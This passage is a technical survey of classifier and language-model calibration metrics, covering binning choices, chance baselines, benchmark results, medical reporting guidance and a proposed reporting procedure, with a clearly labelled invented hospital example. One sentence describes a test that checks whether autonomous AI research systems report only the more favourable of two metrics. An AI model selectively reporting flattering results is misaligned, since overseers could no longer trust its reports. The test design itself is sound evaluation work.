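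*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) ranked up to 23 models on each of 48 two-class biomedical datasets, by AUC and by four other metrics.

| Metric compared with AUC | Median rank correlation | Datasets where the best model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.926 | 19 of 48 |
| Brier score | 0.674 | 26 of 48 |
| Log loss | 0.608 | 28 of 48 |
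| ECE with 15 bins | 0.130 | 44 of 48 |

NeoLsSVM had the best average rank by ECE but the second-worst by AUC. RealTabPFNv2.5 ranked best by AUC but in the middle by ECE, and TabICLv2 ranked best by both Brier score and log loss. Choosing a model by ECE alone would have been a mistake for anyone who needed to separate patients.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, though. By default, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation on datasets with up to 500 cases, which for the 85-case dataset GLI_85 leaves about 17 test cases for 15 bins. They also tuned most of the models for AUC on these tasks. Even under the precision-recall metric, which also measures discrimination, the best model changed on 19 datasets, so many of the leading models must have been close. With a correlation of 0.130, ECE as commonly calculated is a poor guide to discrimination, but true calibration may be more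 closely related to discrimination.

Prati and Johari compared five classifiers that predicted the emotions expressed in music clips, and no two of their four metrics produced the same ranking. This result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single test set of 178 clips, some of the margins were tiny, and their calibration metric, the Brier score, also reflects discrimination.

Their yeast data, where they separated the two parts, are more informative. Logistic regression had the smallest calibration part (0.0024) but also the lowest resolution (0.0217), and its overall score was the worst of the five models. A random forest had a larger calibration part (0.0039) but the highest resolution (0.0277), which gave it the best overall score. This held with both bins and isotonic regression.

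Models can also rank cases well but give poor probabilities. Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, tested the calibration of models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data. Of 290 statistical tests, 166 rejected calibration. A model called MCAT ordered pairs of brain-tumour patients correctly about 82% of the time but failed all five of its tests. Most of the tests used survival curves that Ghawami had to reconstruct from risk scores, which may have added some miscalibration. Of the 15 tests that did not depend on precomputed scores, 12 rejected calibration.

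No model in Ghawami's study combined good discrimination with consistent calibration, but this does not prove that improving one worsens the other. A calibration test is unlikely to reject a model whose predictions barely vary, just as it is unlikely to reject the base-rate forecaster. A two-parameter recalibration reduced MCAT's failures on breast cancer from five of five to two of five without changing its ranking of the patients.

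### Calibration on another dataset

A calibration score describes a model on the population it was measured on. Tao and colleagues found that networks' calibration on one image collection predicted little about their calibration on another. Ferrer and Ramos argue on theoretical grounds that a model can be calibrated for one distribution of cases and miscalibrated for another. They also cite earlier work in which a change of domain affected calibration more than discrimination.

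A change in the base rate is enough to cause this. Suppose a developer recalibrates model A so that its predictions of 0.25 and 0.59 match the observed frequencies, and a clinic then uses it where only 10% of cases are positive. If positive and negative cases otherwise look the same as before, the model ranks them equally well and the AUC does not change. But now only 18% of the cases with a prediction of 0.59 are positive, and 5% of those with a prediction of 0.25, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.28.

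Temperature scaling cannot repair this error, because it multiplies the log odds by a constant, whereas the new base rate requires adding a constant, here −1.87. Ferrer and Ramos saw the same failure in simulations with mismatched class frequencies. A clinic that knows its own base rate can make the correction without new labelled cases, but only if nothing else has changed. If the patients or the equipment also differ, the clinic needs outcomes from its own patients to measure how far off the predictions are.

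## What benchmarks, papers and medical guidelines report

Published calibration results show which metrics people choose, but not which choice is right. Nobody knows exactly how common each choice is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) set out a plan in *Performance metrics in machine learning* for auditing how published studies report metrics, but they have not carried it out.

### Language models and round numbers

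Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports RMS calibration error next to accuracy. Models state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. The benchmark's public code sorts the answers by confidence and puts about 100 in each bin, so the bins are equal-mass. The models tested at launch had errors above 70%, because they usually stated high confidence in wrong answers. With errors that large, the choice of metric hardly matters. For example, a model that states 90% on every question and is right on 10% of them has an ECE, an RMS error and a mean bias of 80%. The choice matters more once models answer most questions correctly.

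Other language models besides GPT-5.2 also tend to state round numbers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models as the models read evidence about biological hypotheses. The models that wrote their probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. One of them repeated its previous probability 68% of the time after a new piece of evidence.

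Clustering makes binned error depend on details that papers rarely discuss. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 100% | 200 | 180 | 90% |

If each stated value gets its own bin, the gaps are 5, 0 and 10 points and the ECE is 0.04. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE depends on which bin includes a value that lies exactly on an edge, and that description doesn't specify which. If 90% belongs to the upper bin, all 1,000 answers share that bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 94%, and the ECE is 0. If 90% belongs to the lower bin, as in Igoe and colleagues' rule, the ECE is 0.04 again.

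Equal-mass bins create a different problem by splitting answers that share the same confidence. With 100 answers per bin, the 400 answers at 95% fill four bins, and the order of the rows in the data file may decide which answer goes where. If the file runs from easy questions to hard ones, all 20 mistakes could land in the fourth bin. The gaps would then be 5, 5, 5 and 15 points, an average of 7.5, even though the confidence is exactly right for the group as a whole. Breaking ties at random removes the dependence on row order but still adds noise. Using one bin for each stated value avoids both problems, although values that a model uses only two or three times need to share a bin with their neighbours.

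### How the confidence is obtained

An evaluator can get a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number, by reading the probability it assigns to its answer internally, or by asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Agreement among ten answers can only be 10%, 20% and so on, so it clusters too. These methods can give different confidences for the same answer, so a calibration score describes the model and the method together.

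Igoe and colleagues measured calibration with smooth calibration error, which needs no bins. For the open model Qwen3, the error was 0.310 when it stated a probability at once and 0.270 when it reasoned first, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. For errors this large, moving from 10 to 20 bins would normally change ECE by much less than that 0.04 difference. Telling models to start from a prior probability of 0.5 also improved calibration modestly, but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

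Researchers also choose how many answers to collect per question. For their main results, Igoe and colleagues asked each text-generating model every question four times and averaged the stated probabilities, which gives more distinct values than a single answer would. The resulting score therefore applies to the average of four answers, not to the single, noisier answer a user gets by asking once.

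### Bin choices in papers of 2026

Papers from 2026 bin predictions in several different ways, and some explain their choice. In *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026) cite two competing rules for the number of bins, either 10 to 20 or the square root of the number of cases. They adopt the square root and use ECE alongside their own significance test, which needs no bins.

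*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores of a shopping site's search engine into probabilities that a customer will click. It calculates ECE with 20 equal-mass bins for each type of device, or for each country, and averages the results. Equal-mass bins suit this task if most click probabilities are low, because equal-width bins would put almost every prediction in the first bin.

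*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins to test models of chronic kidney disease on only 61 patients. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues use ROC-AUC, log loss and squared error as their main metrics for biomedical tables, and add a ranking by ECE with 15 bins.

| Work | Bins for ECE | Data | Other evidence on the probabilities |
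|---|---|---|---|
| Eniolade | 10 equal-width | 61 test patients | MCE, Brier score, reliability diagrams |
| Igoe and colleagues | 10 equal-width, calculated but not reported | 6,000 test cases | Smooth calibration error, Brier score and its parts |
| Baygin and colleagues | 10, 15 and 20 equal-width | 5,000 simulated cases | Brier score, log loss, calibration slope and intercept |
| Berta and colleagues | 15 | 1,791 combinations of model and dataset | Brier score as the main measure |
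| Bajger and colleagues | 20 equal-mass, per device or country | Up to 200 million search listings | Log loss |
| Vennos and colleagues | Square root of the number of cases | Simulations and three case studies | Significance test, reliability diagrams |

A bin count means little without the number of cases. The average ECE that chance gives a perfectly calibrated model is easy to estimate if its predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over that range is $\pi/8$, or about 0.39, and each of the $B$ bins holds $n/B$ cases. Multiplying by the usual factor of 0.8 gives

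$$\text{ECE from chance} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}.$$

Baygin and colleagues simulated 5,000 outcomes from known probabilities. They then halved the log odds to make the predictions too cautious, or doubled them to make the predictions too extreme.

| Bins | Chance, by the formula | Calibrated model | Too cautious | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
| 15 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.106 | 0.094 |
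| 20 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.095 |

The calibrated model's ECE is almost exactly what chance alone would produce, and it rises by nearly half between 10 and 20 bins. The other two models' scores barely change. This pattern should be expected when reporting ECE for a range of bin counts, as Tao and colleagues advise. A score that rises steadily with the number of bins is probably mostly noise.

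In the same simulation, the metrics also disagree for a reason unrelated to binning. The cautious model scores slightly worse than the extreme one on ECE and the Brier score (0.170 against 0.168 for the Brier score) but better on log loss (0.519 against 0.547), because log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely.

By the formula, the square-root rule needs a great deal of data. With 10,000 cases, it gives 100 bins, and chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.031, compared with 0.012 for 15 bins. Reducing the chance contribution to 0.01 takes about 15,000 cases with 15 bins and nearly a million with the square-root rule. The rule's advantage is that errors within a bin cancel each other out less and less as the data grow.

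For Eniolade's 61 test patients, the formula gives 0.13 with ten bins, though the real figure would be lower for models that predict risks near 0% or 100% for almost every patient. The published results also show how unstable ECE is in such small samples. The same unadjusted logistic regression had an ECE of 0.263 on 60 validation patients and 0.345 on the 61 test patients.

After recalibration, a random forest had an ECE of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.000. Eniolade calculated the interval by resampling the test patients, which can't produce mistakes that the original data lack. If the forest gave every patient a probability of 0% or 100%, as an ECE of zero suggests, then all 61 predictions were correct, but the true error rate could still be almost 5%. Eniolade also chose the best version of each model by its ECE on these same patients, which makes the results look better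 than they would on new patients.

Eniolade then applied the models to 97 hospital patients in Boston and set a pass mark of 0.10 for ECE. With 97 patients, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions filled all ten bins evenly would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone, so it would fail roughly half the time. Every model in this study scored between 0.68 and 0.76, so this did not affect the verdict. Kidney disease was much rarer among the Boston patients (24% against 63%), and seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing and were filled in with typical values from the training data.

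### A clinical study that changed its bins

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* reports a more thorough check. The researchers predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. They calculated ECE with ten bins for the main results, then repeated the calculation with four other bin counts. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

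| Model's inputs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.84 | 2.81 |
| Records and X-rays | 1.85 | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 3.26 |
| X-rays | 9.26 | 9.41 | 9.55 | 9.59 | 10.01 |

The order of the models never changes. The best score grows more than two and a half times between 5 and 50 bins, while the worst grows by 8%, as one would expect if chance caused most of the increase.

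The study's main finding, that error is higher for patients who have a condition, also held across the bin counts. The records model's error was about 60% for patients with the condition and 14% for the others, and neither figure changed by more than a percentage point.

However, the stability of these figures does not show that the model is miscalibrated. The researchers calculated the error separately for patients with and without the condition, and a model can be calibrated across all patients without being calibrated within either group. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 5% probability of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it predicts "no disease" with 95% confidence for everyone. That prediction is wrong for every sick patient and right for every healthy one, so the error is 95% among the sick and 5% among the healthy.

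The published results for rare conditions are similar to this example. About 5% of patients had a disease in the upper respiratory group (a figure calculated from the study's Brier scores). The records model's error was 92% for patients with these diseases and 6% for those without, while its overall ECE was 1%. Changing the bins could not have revealed the problem, because it comes from how the researchers grouped the patients. The 92% error does show that the model missed most of the sick patients with high confidence. This matters for the study's practical question of whether a model can safely pass its uncertain cases to a doctor.

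The researchers also calculated ECE with equal-mass bins, and one result changed a lot. A version of the combined model trained with more emphasis on rare conditions had an average ECE of 4.9% with ordinary bins and 20.3% with equal-mass bins.

Different binning is unlikely to explain a gap that large. For one condition, which about 9% of patients had, the two values were 9.6% and 30.7%. The equal-mass results imply that the model gave an average probability of about 57% to patients with the condition and 38% to those without it, or 40% overall. It therefore overestimated risk by about 31 points on average, and a binned ECE of the same probabilities cannot be smaller than that. The 9.6% must measure something else, most likely the gap between the model's confidence in its yes-or-no answers and its accuracy. If so, the model was fairly well calibrated about whether its answers were right,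 even though it was badly calibrated about the patients' risk.

The researchers also reported the Brier score, which got worse with the special training too. They read all these extra results as confirming their main finding. The 31-point bias is probably the more important discovery for a doctor who wants to use the probabilities, and recalculating the original ECE with more bins would not have revealed it.

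### A benchmark that reported intervals

Each case in the benchmark by Igoe and colleagues presents a biological hypothesis, such as "this drug increases the activity of this gene in this type of cancer cell", with up to 16 related experimental results. The model states the probability that a further, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

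Igoe and colleagues tested existing models alongside Ibis0, their name for the versions of Qwen3 they trained on the task. One version writes its probability as text, and another, the classifier, outputs it directly as a number. The results below are averages over three areas of biology, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Smooth calibration error | ROC-AUC | Calibration part | Resolution |
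|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 (0.003–0.019) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 (0.279–0.296) | 0.260 (0.249–0.271) | 0.737 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 (0.269–0.285) | 0.239 (0.229–0.251) | 0.752 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Ibis0, written probability | 0.193 (0.189–0.198) | 0.032 (0.026–0.045) | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 (0.171–0.183) | 0.066 (0.059–0.076) | 0.820 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

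The classifier has the better Brier score but about twice the calibration error of the version that writes its probability. Neither pair of intervals overlaps, so the two metrics really do rank them differently. The classifier has the better Brier score because it gains 0.021 through better resolution and loses only about 0.006 through poorer calibration, as the last two columns show.

Igoe and colleagues describe the Brier scores of GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 as not significantly better than the base rate. Their intervals support the stronger statement that both models did worse than someone who always answered 50%. That person would score 0.25, and both intervals lie entirely above it, where scores are worse. The models still ranked the hypotheses fairly well.

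Calibration differed widely between areas, which the average doesn't show. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.332 on drug experiments and 0.079 on genetic associations. Its Brier score on genetic associations was 0.202, clearly better than always predicting the base rate would give.

In the table, the constant forecaster has a calibration error of exactly zero, but its interval starts at 0.003. This is because Igoe and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing new samples from the test cases, and in almost every sample slightly more or less than half of the hypotheses are supported. The error can't go below zero, so these deviations can only raise it. Igoe and colleagues warn readers to use the intervals to compare models, not as a range for the true value when the error is near zero.

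They calculated binned ECE but left it out because it depends on the number and position of the bin edges. They replaced it with a metric they call sMECE, which fits a smooth curve to the outcomes. The curve's bandwidth depends on the spread of the predictions and the number of cases. They chose that rule themselves, so the metric still involves tuning. sMECE, smECE and SMECE are three different metrics whose names differ only in capitalization. The calibration part and the resolution in the table still come from ten equal-width bins.

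None of the five metrics shows whether the models' probabilities were too high or too low overall. The reliability diagrams do show this. The curves for the existing models lie above the diagonal, which means that these models gave hypotheses too low a probability overall. Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident, although that word usually means that a model's probabilities are too close to 50%.

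### Medicine and medical imaging

The direction of miscalibration matters in medicine because overestimating a risk leads to unnecessary treatment and underestimating it leaves patients untreated. The 2025 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* covers 32 performance measures for medical prediction models. It recommends a calibration plot (also called a reliability diagram), ROC-AUC for discrimination, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome.

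Baygin and colleagues simulated models that show why a plot is more useful to a doctor than a single summary number. The cautious and extreme models have almost the same ECE, 0.106 and 0.094. The table shows what each would predict for three patients, calculated from how Baygin and colleagues distorted the log odds.

| True risk | Cautious model predicts | Extreme model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 27% | 2% |
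| 27% | 38% | 12% |
| 73% | 62% | 88% |

Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose risk is at least 20%. The cautious model would lead the doctor to treat the first patient unnecessarily, and the extreme model would lead the doctor not to treat the second patient, who should have been treated. ECE can't distinguish these two errors, but in a calibration plot the two curves bend in opposite directions, and the doctor can see how far off each model is near 20%. The calibration slope also separates the models (2.08 for the cautious one and 0.52 for the extreme one), though it can miss errors that a plot shows.

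A calibration plot needs enough patients to be readable. If Eniolade's 61 test patients were spread evenly over ten bins, each point would represent about six people, and a group with a true risk of 50% could easily have an observed rate of 33% or 67%.

Many medical studies do not assess calibration. Eniolade cites a review of kidney-disease models in which researchers had checked calibration on patients from outside the original study for only eight models that predict who develops the disease and five that predict how it progresses.

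Under TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, authors should specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance, including calibration, but they can choose which ones to use. Eniolade drew on the guideline for a checklist of readiness for clinical use, but added the pass mark of 0.10 for ECE.

In medical imaging, the Metrics Reloaded guidance recommends choosing metrics to suit the problem an image-analysis program has to solve, so it has no single default for every task. Citing related work on the pitfalls of image-analysis metrics, Vennos and colleagues warn that ECE and MCE can be identical or far apart on the same data, depending on the number of bins.

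A search for an official standard that names a particular calibration metric found none.

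## One standard metric or a panel: arguments and a reporting procedure

Published calibration results are hard to compare because researchers choose different metrics, bins and kinds of probability. To address this, everyone could report one standard metric, or a panel of several metrics, all computed for the same model and data.

### The case for a standard

If every paper reported the same number, readers could compare models from different papers without rerunning them. Leaderboards also have to rank models, and regulators who want to keep badly calibrated models off the market have to set a threshold, and both tasks are much easier with one number than with eight.

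A standard would also stop authors from choosing whichever metric makes their method look best. Wibbeke and colleagues warn of this in regression. The risk is just as real in classification, where six of eight recalibration methods came first under at least one of Nixon and colleagues' 32 metrics. Selective choice is hard to prove because authors can give a good reason for using almost any calibration metric. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) avoids this problem in a test for AI systems that carry out research on their own. The test offers a system two invented metrics that are equally justified but disagree when the testers add noise, so the system has no good reason to report only the more favourable one.

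Nixon and colleagues want a single number because it makes benchmarking easy, but they want a better one than ECE. Their preferred default uses equal-mass bins, treats classes separately and squares the gaps, and they also object to counting only the top label. This still leaves open one of their five settings, the threshold below which probabilities are ignored. In their rankings, class-wise histogram binning comes first without a threshold. When the metric leaves out probabilities below 0.01, it drops to sixth and neural network scaling comes first. A standard would have to fix every setting, including the ones that look minor.

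Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues make the strongest case for cumulative methods, which they think practitioners should probably adopt as standard practice. Two such methods, the KS and Kuiper statistics, have no settings, so "fudging their results is simply impossible". When they tested a classifier on a single ImageNet class, 1,300 pictures of night snakes, its ECE ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the number of bins, whereas its KS error had only one value, 0.081.

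An author can still choose between two cumulative statistics, though. The same classifier was worse calibrated on night snakes than on sidewinders by KS (0.081 against 0.071), but better by the Kuiper statistic (0.083 against 0.108). The running sum for sidewinders went well above zero and then well below it, and only the Kuiper statistic measures that full range. Chance may also have contributed, since values like these can easily vary by 0.01 between samples.

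Even a standard that fully specified the metric would not make all results comparable. Chance raises ECE more on small test sets, so with 15 equal-width bins and a pass mark of 0.03, a perfectly calibrated model could easily fail on 1,000 cases and pass on 10,000. The standard would also have to fix the number of cases or allow for the effect of chance.

Developers also optimize for a metric once it becomes the standard. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that they can lower ECE artificially without making a model more useful. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites the extreme example of a trivial predictor that always outputs the average confidence and beats real recalibration methods on standard metrics. Like the base-rate forecaster, this predictor can have an ECE of zero without helping users tell which answers to trust.

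### The case for a panel

The main argument for a panel is that different metrics detect different faults. In the experiments in *JUCAL*, a method called calibrate-then-pool came second overall on all the other metrics but was one of the worst on ECE, probably because averaging calibrated forecasts tends to make them underconfident. If so, another round of temperature scaling would fix most of the problem. But a developer might discard the method after seeing only its ECE, or would miss the problem after seeing only the other metrics.

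Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, propose a set of five complementary indices. The first is local and compares the gap in one bin with the largest gap possible there. Their geometric definition simplifies to

$$\text{local index} = 1 - \frac{|\bar y_b - \bar p_b|}{\max(\bar p_b,\, 1-\bar p_b)},$$

so 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as possible. The global index averages this over all the bins, weighted by the number of cases. Two more indices average it only over the bins where predictions are too high, or only over those where they are too low, and the fifth is the difference between those two.

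On a set of chest X-rays, an image model had a global index of 0.850 but a local index of 0.205 for predictions between 0.4 and 0.5. That bin held about 14 of the 624 test images. The formula gives 0.205 if the model's average prediction in the bin was 0.44 and none of the 14 patients had pneumonia, which would happen about three times in 10,000 if the model were well calibrated there. The next-worst bin was just above 0.5. Predictions in these two bins are the most likely to affect a diagnosis if doctors use 0.5 as the cutoff, but the global index barely reflects the problem because few images fall there.

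The evidence for these five indices is weaker than the argument for having several. All five come from the same bins, so they share any error that the binning introduces. The published values of the fifth index also don't match its definition. For one class of tissue images, the definition gives −0.583, but the table lists 0.009. Famiglini and colleagues report a simulation in which the global index was closer to the true error than ECE was, but they always assigned each case to its most probable class, the same rounding of probabilities that made Leznik's comparison unfair to ECE.

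Lane takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the choice of metric should depend on the context. For showing compliance with regulations, for instance, Lane counts the cumulative metrics' lack of arbitrary settings as an advantage. This advice is sensible for someone with a specific application but less helpful for a benchmark whose users have many.

The other argument for a panel is that a conclusion is more reliable if it holds across several reasonable metrics and bin counts. A method that scores best on ECE at 10 and 20 bins, on KS and on the Brier score probably didn't do so because of where the bin edges happened to fall. But this check covers only the choices that researchers varied. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, for example, changing the bin count could not reveal the problem with separating patients by outcome.

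### How much evidence ten agreeing metrics provide

Many metrics measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a recalibration method, uses ten metrics for top-label calibration alone. Eight estimate either the average gap or the RMS gap, with different bins, kernels or corrections. The other two are KS and a kernel metric.

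If $m$ metrics have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent metrics would. Ten metrics with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and even with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 1.8. High correlations are common before recalibration, as Tao and colleagues found for most of their metrics. In an ImageNet comparison that Lane describes, KS, ECE, a kernel version of ECE, MCE and the Brier score all gave similar rankings of the best recalibration methods.

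Redundant metrics also share blind spots. *h-calibration* leaves out two proper scores, the Brier score and log loss, because they depend on both calibration and how well a model tells cases apart. But a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80% would score nearly perfectly on all ten top-label metrics, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score would therefore provide more information than adding an eleventh calibration metric.

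A better way to build a panel is to drop metrics that duplicate others. Lane describes a comparison of calibration metrics for object detectors in which two metrics behaved very similarly. The researchers recommended only one of them, along with a different kind of metric that gives more weight to confident correct detections.

### Several winners, or none

A panel gives authors more chances to claim a win. Suppose two models are equally well calibrated, and the author of one tests the difference on ten independent metrics at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the author's model, so the chance of at least one false win is

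$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%.$$

Many papers print the best number in bold without testing the differences. With that practice, a paper's own model would almost certainly win on at least one metric in a panel. Correlated metrics give fewer chances of a false win, but for the same reason they add less evidence when they agree.

If a regulator requires a model to pass five independent tests, each of which wrongly fails 5% of calibrated models, about 23% of calibrated models will fail at least one. The regulator can make each test more lenient, but then more miscalibrated models will pass.

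A panel also doesn't identify a best model when its metrics disagree. Sometimes that is the right result. Of the constructed models A, B and C, the insurer should choose B and the hospital planning its beds should choose C, so naming one winner would mislead one of them. But a leaderboard still has to rank the models, and a developer can usually deploy only one.

Composite scores settle such disagreements by combining the metrics into one number. Tao and colleagues note that the network with the lowest ECE may not be accurate enough to use, so they propose a harmonic calibration score:

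$$\text{HCS}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta)\,\text{Acc}\,(1-\text{ECE})}{\beta\,\text{Acc} + (1-\text{ECE})}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives calibration more weight. Suppose one network has 95% accuracy and an ECE of 8%, while another has 91% accuracy and an ECE of 2%.

| Weight | 95% accuracy, 8% ECE | 91% accuracy, 2% ECE |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.935 | **0.944** |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | **0.940** | 0.932 |

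The winner depends on $\beta$, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how much. For accurate, well-calibrated networks, the formula counts one percentage point of ECE as much as about $\beta$ points of accuracy. There is no general reason for that ratio to match anyone's losses. Equating the two is also odd because temperature scaling can often remove most of the first network's ECE without changing its answers, whereas raising the second network's accuracy requires a better network. The Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination, but its weights come from the losses of users with different thresholds.

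### One primary metric, named in advance

A compromise is to base the conclusion on one metric and use the others to check it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), where ECE stands for electrical and computer engineering, recommends this for engineering research in general. It says students often make the mistake of reporting many metrics and then emphasising whichever looks best. Its remedy is to choose, before running the experiment, one primary metric that fits the main claim, and then to report a few secondary metrics whether or not they are flattering.

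Baygin and colleagues apply a similar division to calibration. They recommend log loss or the Brier score as the primary metric when people use probabilities to make decisions or communicate risk. They treat the calibration slope and intercept, a reliability diagram, and ECE reported with its bins as complementary.

This arrangement avoids most of the problems above. There is one winner, extra metrics don't create extra chances to claim victory, and the secondary metrics can still reveal a fault that the primary one misses. However, an author who has invented a form of histogram binning knows in advance that ECE will probably favour it, and can name ECE as the primary metric without breaking the rule. A benchmark organiser can prevent this by choosing the primary metric for all entrants.

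Publishing each case's prediction and outcome would help even more, because anyone could then calculate any metric, including metrics invented after the paper appeared. In their checklist, Baygin and colleagues ask researchers to release either the confusion matrix (the counts of right and wrong answers by class) or a file of predictions. Calibration requires the file, because a confusion matrix contains no probabilities. Releasing these files would meet much of the need for comparability without requiring the field to agree on a metric, although hospitals may not be free to release them.

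### A reporting procedure

The following procedure combines these proposals with the evidence on bins, noise and proper scores. No single source recommends all of it.

1. **Fix the decision and the kind of calibration.** Write down who will use the probabilities, what they will do with them and whether they need top-label, class-wise or full calibration.
2. **Name the primary metric before seeing any test results,** with every setting. If users share a known threshold, net benefit is a good choice. If their thresholds vary, a proper score is better. If the model is already in use and the question is only whether its probabilities are right, use a calibration metric.
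3. **Plot the calibration curve with intervals,** along with a histogram of the predictions.
4. **Report ECE at several bin counts,** such as 5, 10 and 20, each beside the value that a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same predictions.
5. **Report the mean bias with its sign,** so that readers know whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.
6. **Add a metric without bins,** such as KS or the Kuiper statistic.
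7. **Add a proper score,** if the primary metric isn't one already, and the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.
8. **Repeat the main results for subgroups** chosen in advance.
9. **Test paired differences between models,** using the same cases for both.
10. **Release the predictions and outcomes** if possible.

The baseline in step 4 is the average ECE that chance alone would produce, and computing it takes only a few lines of code. Each simulation keeps the model's predictions but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that a case with a prediction of 0.7 has a 70% probability of a positive outcome. The baseline is the average ECE over about 1,000 simulations. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. For top-label calibration, the simulated outcome is whether the answer is right.

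Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, which also resamples the predictions and draws the outcomes from an estimated calibration curve. Drawing the outcomes from the diagonal instead gives a baseline for perfect calibration. The same simulation works for KS or any other metric. Lane also points out that with enough data a significance test will reject every real model, so the size of the error matters as well as whether it exceeds the baseline.

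For step 9, the evaluator draws cases at random with replacement, calculates both models' scores on that sample, records the difference, and repeats the process. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. This method, called the bootstrap, works well for the Brier score. Like Igoe and colleagues' intervals, it works less well for a calibration error near zero.

Resampling has to draw independent units. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 700 recordings from ten people and an accuracy of 0.857. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval from 0.829 to 0.881, but resampling by person gives 0.677 to 0.916. The same applies to calibration metrics whenever several cases come from one patient, document or photograph.

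### A sample report on invented data

The data in this example are invented. A hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days and offers a nurse visit to those above a risk threshold. The threshold moves between about 10% and 50% as staffing changes, so the hospital names the Brier score as its primary metric. It is choosing between two ways to recalibrate its model, a smooth scaling method and histogram binning with five output values. The hospital fitted both on earlier patients and now tests them on 6,000 new ones. Each row of the table stands for 600 patients with the same predictions.

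| Readmitted | Observed frequency | Scaling predicts | Binning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 42 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 78 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 174 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 192 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 240 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 318 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 384 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The hospital's report would contain the numbers below and a calibration curve plotted from these rows. Brackets after ECE and KS give the average value for a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions. These averages come from the normal approximation, which is close to what a simulation would give with so many cases per bin, though the KS average is slightly too high because many patients share a prediction. Brackets after the mean bias give a 95% interval.

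| Metric | Scaling | Binning |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (primary) | 0.1640 | 0.1653 |
| ECE, 5 bins | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.002 (0.007) |
| ECE, 10 bins | 0.010 (0.011) | 0.008 (0.009) |
| ECE, 20 bins | 0.014 (0.013) | 0.008 (0.009) |
| KS calibration error | 0.008 (0.007) | 0.002 (0.007) |
| Mean bias | +0.008 (−0.002 to 0.018) | 0.000 (−0.010 to 0.010) |
| Mean bias, aged 80 or over | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
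| Mean bias, under 80 | +0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |

Both methods improve on the Brier score of 0.1998 that always predicting the base rate of 27.6% would give. Scaling is the better of the two by 0.0013, with a paired 95% interval from 0.0003 to 0.0023. The separate intervals for the two scores are each about ±0.005 and overlap almost completely. The paired interval is much narrower because both methods do badly on the same unpredictable patients, and pairing removes that shared variation.

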